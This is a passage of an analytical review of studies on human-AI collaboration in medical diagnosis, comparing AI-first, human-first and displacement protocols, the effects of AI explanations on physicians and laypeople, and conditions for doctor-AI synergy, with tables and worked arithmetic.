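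### What radiologists say they want

Natali, who finished her doctorate in 2026, concludes that friction can reduce inappropriate reliance on AI without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. The spine experiments are weak support for this. They were too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy, and neither compared friction with ordinary advice, so they can't show that friction reduced reliance.

In a newer study of what radiologists prefer, she, Rubegni and colleagues had eleven radiologists in the Swiss canton of Ticino try two mock-up systems on MRI cases. One gave a single diagnosis to accept or reject. The other offered three or four possible diagnoses, each with brief evidence and example images. The radiologists thought the second would fit much better into their work (a median rating of 5.0 against 3.4, p = .016 after correction for multiple comparisons) and would be no harder to use.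 They also leaned towards using it themselves, but that difference could be due to chance. Several warned that a system that only gives answers could stop trainees from learning.

These are opinions about a prototype, and the researchers did not set out to measure whether either version made the radiologists more accurate. An experiment by another group, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to doubt that the preferred version would. It compared several ways for a language model to present its diagnosis to physicians. Accuracy was 9.7% higher when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it listed possible diagnoses, and 7.2% higher than when it gave an answer without an explanation. The list is the format closest to the one the Ticino radiologists preferred.

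### Explanations for doctors and for laypeople

Patients may have more reason than doctors to decide first. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (2026), a Nature Medicine study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 laypeople on images of skin conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

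Laypeople followed the written explanations whether the explanations were right or wrong. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), their accuracy rose by 13.4% with an explanation when the AI was correct. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone.

The physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. This is a mild case of the white-box paradox. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

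HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* also reports that participants in the study relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. The findings suggest asking users to commit to a first hypothesis. That would protect laypeople from the AI's persuasive mistakes. Physicians mostly resisted those mistakes anyway, so committing first might protect them little and make them miss some good advice.

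### Nobody has yet tested skill over months

None of these experiments followed doctors through months of use, so none could show whether human-first preserves skill, the main reason to accept its drawbacks. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to AI-first, human-first or no AI for perhaps a year, and have all of them diagnose fresh cases without AI at the start and end. If the human-first doctors kept their accuracy and the AI-first doctors lost some, that would confirm Cabitza's conjecture.

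The human-first procedure makes doctors practise on every case, and seeing the AI's answer straight afterwards may teach them something. But a doctor who knows that an answer is coming can enter a quick guess and wait for it. In the 2025 trial, 6 of the 43 physicians in the human-first group failed to follow the procedure on every case, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers, even though the session lasted only an hour and a researcher was on the call.

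## Hiding the AI's advice from the first doctor, and choosing among protocols (2025 to 2026)

A doctor who never sees the AI's answer can't copy it or wait for it. In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza and colleagues examined a protocol based on this idea, which they call displacement. As in the 2021 majority rule, the first doctor's diagnosis stands if it matches the AI's answer, and otherwise a second doctor, who has seen neither answer, decides.

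The researchers compared displacement with four alternatives on four data sets. Two came from the 2023 knee MRI and ECG experiments. In the third, 16 orthopaedists looked for spine fractures in 18 X-rays. In the fourth, which was much larger, 256 specialists and trainees judged up to 90 short endoscopy videos for bleeding, inflammation or active ulcerative colitis. No one tested AI-first on the X-rays or the videos. The table gives percentages of correct diagnoses.

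| Protocol | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-first | 84 | 82 | – | – |
| Human-first | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Displacement | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |
| Doctors alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |

Displacement performed best on three data sets. AI-first performed best on the ECGs, where displacement did worse than the AI alone. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no single protocol is best everywhere. On the X-rays, displacement was only one point ahead of human-first, and the difference was not significant. On the videos, its narrow lead over the AI alone is uncertain because the paper gives the AI's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84% in different places.

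### No doctor worked under displacement

The displacement figures come from a simulation. As in 2021, a computer combined diagnoses that doctors had recorded on their own, this time drawing doctors and cases at random.

Real second readers might behave differently. They would know that every case they receive is disputed, which could make them more careful or more suspicious. If a second reader learns the first doctor's answer to a yes-or-no question, she also knows the AI's answer, because the two disagreed.

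The MRI comparison with AI-first is also weak because the 87% for displacement comes from the human-first scans, which may have been harder or easier than the AI-first ones. Cabitza and colleagues call the difference significant, but they calculated displacement's margin of error from the number of simulated runs, so more runs would shrink it without adding any doctors or scans.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

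Let H be the accuracy of the average doctor and A the accuracy of the AI. If everyone's errors are independent, displacement gives the right answer in three situations:

- The first doctor and the AI are both right: H × A.
- The first doctor is wrong, but the AI and the second doctor are right: (1 − H) × A × H.
- The AI is wrong, but both doctors are right: H × (1 − A) × H.

For the MRI scans, this gives .76 × .80 + .24 × .80 × .76 + .76 × .20 × .76 = .87, the same as the simulation. The sum simplifies to H + H(1 − H)(2A − 1), so displacement beats a single doctor whenever the AI is right more than half the time. In an example from Cabitza and colleagues, an AI that is right only about 70% of the time would raise doctors' accuracy from 85% to 90%.

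They present this as a benefit of combining people with AI, but as in 2021, most of it comes from having more readers. If a third doctor, also 76% accurate, replaces the AI, the same formula gives 85%. This comparison, which is not in the paper, implies that about nine of the eleven points gained over a single doctor would have come from any extra reader of ordinary skill.

The AI mainly reduces the doctors' work. By the same arithmetic, displacement needs about 1.3 human readings per scan, while a vote of three doctors needs about 2.4, even if the third reads only when the first two disagree.

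Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied the same rule under another name and found a similar saving. They applied it to recorded judgments in six data sets, two on skin cancer and the others on deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, the rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. One practical advantage over a human vote is that a hospital can trade false alarms against missed disease by adjusting the AI's threshold for classifying a case as abnormal.

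### When the AI does better alone

In all six of those data sets, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the rule. As with majority voting in 2021, two doctors can outvote an AI that is right. If errors are independent, displacement beats the AI only when A is below H² / (H² + (1 − H)²). At that value, two doctors who contradict the AI are right half the time.

The limit is 91% for the MRI radiologists, well above their AI's accuracy of 80%. For the ECG readers, who were 54% accurate, the limit is only 58%. Their AI was 70% accurate, which is why displacement did worse than the AI there.

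The limit is lower when doctors tend to misread the same cases, because their agreement is then weaker evidence. For example, if the correlation between two radiologists' errors were 0.3, the limit for the MRI scans would fall from 91% to about 85%. Berger and colleagues found shared errors in all their data sets. They use this to explain the machine's lead, which appeared even where the machine was only slightly better than a single person.

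Some current diagnostic systems are far more accurate than the doctors they were tested against. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a system that works through a case by choosing questions and tests step by step. On 304 very hard published cases, it was right 83% of the time, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, and hospitals would normally send cases as hard as the published ones to specialists.

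The limit does not directly apply to such cases, because they are not yes-or-no questions. Two doctors who independently name the same rare disease are probably right, since there are so many possible wrong answers. But three readers may also give three different answers, leaving no majority. With a gap as wide as 83% to 36%, the first doctor would disagree with the AI in at least about half of the cases. Letting a second generalist settle these disagreements would lose many correct answers.

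### Kasparov's law, tested again

A retest of Kasparov's law also used an AI that was more accurate than a simple vote. Papale and colleagues reported it at a workshop in 2025, and Cabitza published what appears to be the same experiment in *Process over Skill* (2026). Sixteen radiologists each judged 18 X-rays for fractures, and a simulated AI was right on 16 of them (89%). As in the 2021 study, the researchers recorded separate judgments and combined them afterwards by different rules.

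Three rules did best, with accuracies of 91% to 92% overall and up to 97% for teams of stronger radiologists and 92% for teams of weaker ones. Majority voting, the joint winner in 2021, reached only 82%, less than the AI alone. A likely reason is the gap in skill between the AI and the weaker doctors, which was absent in 2021. One of the winning rules settles a split by comparing the dissenter's accuracy with the average accuracy of the other two, so an accurate AI can overrule two weaker doctors.

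Papale and colleagues found that weaker radiologists using a better rule beat stronger radiologists using a worse one, as Kasparov's law predicts. The comparison has two problems, which bias the result in opposite directions.

The first concerns the radiologists, whom the researchers called strong or weak according to whether their accuracy was above or below the median. The researchers report no separate set of cases for this ranking, so they seem to have used the same 18 X-rays for ranking and scoring. Each X-ray counts for more than five percentage points of accuracy, so luck must have placed some radiologists in the wrong half. This makes the strong group look better, and the weak group worse, than they would on new X-rays. The 97% is therefore probably too high, but the bias makes Kasparov's law harder to confirm.

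The other problem is that rules were classed as superior or inferior by how they performed in this same experiment. Comparing weak readers under the rules that turned out well with strong readers under the rules that turned out badly makes the law easier to confirm. A fair test would choose the rules and rank the readers on one set of X-rays, then score everyone on another. The weaker teams' best result was also only three points above the AI's result alone.

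### A chart for choosing a protocol

Cabitza and colleagues turned the five-protocol study into a chart that a hospital could use to choose a protocol. For each combination of the doctors' accuracy (H), the AI's accuracy (A) and the doctors' appropriate reliance (R), the chart shows which protocol has the highest predicted accuracy. Appropriate reliance means how well the doctors accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

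The displacement formula uses only H and A. For AI-first, the prediction is the larger of R and A. For human-first, it is H × A + (H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A) × R. This means the final diagnosis is right if the doctor and the AI were both right, or if they disagreed and the doctor settled on the correct answer.

These formulas ranked the most accurate of the tested protocols first in all four data sets, which Cabitza and colleagues count as validation. But they published predictions only for the top-ranked protocols, and the formula predicts human-first accuracy poorly. With the published inputs, it gives 77% for the X-rays, where doctors actually reached 88%, and 78% for the ECGs, where they reached 66%.

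The definition of R is the likely cause. Cabitza and colleagues measure it as a share of all cases, and they include some cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed and only the doctor's confidence changed. The formula needs something else, the share of disagreements that the doctor resolves correctly. Counts published by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make it possible to work out that share. It is 49% for the MRI scans, 55% for the ECGs, 86% for the X-rays and 55% for the videos. With these values, the predictions are much closer:

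| Human-first accuracy (%) | Observed | Predicted from published R | Predicted from resolved disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 77 | 70 | 78 |
| ECG | 66 | 78 | 65 |
| Spine X-ray | 88 | 77 | 91 |
| Endoscopy | 80 | 80 | 82 |

But with the correction, the chart is no longer right about AI-first in the one case where it had been, the ECGs. AI-first comes out best there on the chart because the published R is 84%. With an R of 55%, the formula predicts 70% for AI-first, the same as the AI alone and 12 points below the observed result.

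The AI-first formula is also doubtful because it can never predict a result below the AI's own accuracy, yet the veterinary radiologists and the physicians in the 2025 trial both scored a few points below their AI when they saw its advice first. The displacement formula has the best record of the three, with predictions within about a point of the simulation on every data set except endoscopy, where it was about three points too high.

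### What it takes to beat both the doctor and the AI

Campagner and colleagues use the same kind of counts to set out when synergy occurs, meaning a final accuracy above both the unaided doctor's and the AI's. Suppose first that the doctor never changes a diagnosis the AI agrees with. Only disagreements can then make a difference, and synergy requires two things:

- Human correction: doctors reject wrong advice more often than they reject right advice.
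- Algorithmic correction: doctors accept right advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

"More often" refers to the number of cases. The first condition makes the team more accurate than the AI, because rejecting a wrong answer gains the team a case and rejecting a right answer loses it one. The second makes the team more accurate than the unaided doctor in the same way. The paper's first theorem is that, under this assumption, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for the team to outperform both.

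Doctors sometimes abandon a diagnosis that the AI shares. The 2025 chart assumes these changes are negligible, but a later theorem accounts for them by requiring each surplus to exceed the net number of right answers lost through them. In the X-ray data, doctors made 26 such changes in 288 readings and lost a net total of six right answers, far fewer than the surpluses of 36 and 33 from disagreements.

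The researchers applied the theory to seven sets of human-first data: the MRI, ECG and X-ray experiments, the three parts of the endoscopy study, and a separate study in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 videos of growths in the colon with a real AI. The text describes the X-ray data as seven doctors reading 12 images, but the counts fit 16 doctors and 18 images. The last four columns count cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed.

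| Study | Doctor / AI / final accuracy (%) | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76 / 80 / 77 | 202 | 238 | 46 | 21 |
| ECG | 59 / 70 / 66 | 71 | 102 | 71 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 / 83 / 78 | 410 | 649 | 376 | 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 / 81 / 80 | 336 | 350 | 184 | 61 |
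| Endoscopy, colitis | 83 / 80 / 84 | 494 | 345 | 174 | 141 |
| Colon growths | 77 / 73 / 80 | 954 | 251 | 827 | 540 |
| Spine X-ray | 79 / 78 / 88 | 45 | 9 | 38 | 5 |

Synergy occurred in the last three studies. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, so the AI's advice did more good than harm in each. Human correction failed in the first four, which are also the four in which the AI was more accurate than the doctors.

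Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes doctors less likely to step in when it is wrong. Their own counts point instead to doctors rejecting good advice. The MRI radiologists rejected 84% of the correct advice that contradicted them, while the endoscopists judging colon growths rejected 23%. The radiologists were better at resisting bad advice. When they had the right diagnosis and the AI was wrong, they kept their diagnosis 91% of the time, compared with 64% for the endoscopists. Yet the endoscopists' study produced synergy and the MRI study did not.

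So the radiologists' problem was again self-anchoring, not automation bias. The other three failures look similar, since doctors rejected right advice several times as often as they accepted wrong advice. Encouraging them to challenge the AI more would probably have made things worse. A simpler reason synergy is rare with a strong AI is that it leaves doctors fewer errors to catch.

The theorems follow from the definitions and hold in any data set, so the seven studies illustrate them but could not have refuted them. The theorems are still useful for finding where a protocol loses accuracy. For displacement with independent errors, for instance, human correction becomes the limit on the AI's accuracy given earlier, and algorithmic correction becomes the requirement that the AI be more accurate than a coin toss.

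The theory also shows that appropriate reliance differs from synergy. In the colitis study, doctors rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it, but the team still did better than either the doctors or the AI alone, because the doctors caught so many of the AI's errors.

### Start with a human-first pilot

Cabitza and colleagues recommend that a hospital choosing a protocol run a human-first pilot on its own cases, which gives all three inputs for the chart. If several doctors read the same cases, the hospital can also simulate displacement directly from their unaided diagnoses, without assuming that errors are independent. It would also help to record the four counts in the table above, which show whether the doctors are too trusting or too stubborn. A hospital considering AI-first should test it separately, because the formula predicts its results poorly.

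Besides accuracy, Cabitza and colleagues compare protocols by how many human judgments they take, how badly the work would suffer if the AI failed, and how much skill doctors might lose. Per 100 cases, they count 100 judgments for AI-first and 200 for human-first. Displacement takes 100 plus one more for each disagreement, or 132 for the MRI scans. Counting this way overstates the work human-first requires, because a doctor who reconsiders her own diagnosis needs less time than a colleague who starts from scratch.

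The ratings for dependence and loss of skill are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. When two protocols are about equally accurate, the researchers advise choosing the one less likely to erode skill, and they rate human-first as safer than displacement. That ranking is questionable because every doctor diagnoses without AI under displacement, which should keep skills in use at least as well. However, the first doctor never learns that the AI disagreed, and so can't learn from it. Choosing human-first over displacement would lower accuracy by one point on the X-rays and five points on the endoscopy videos.
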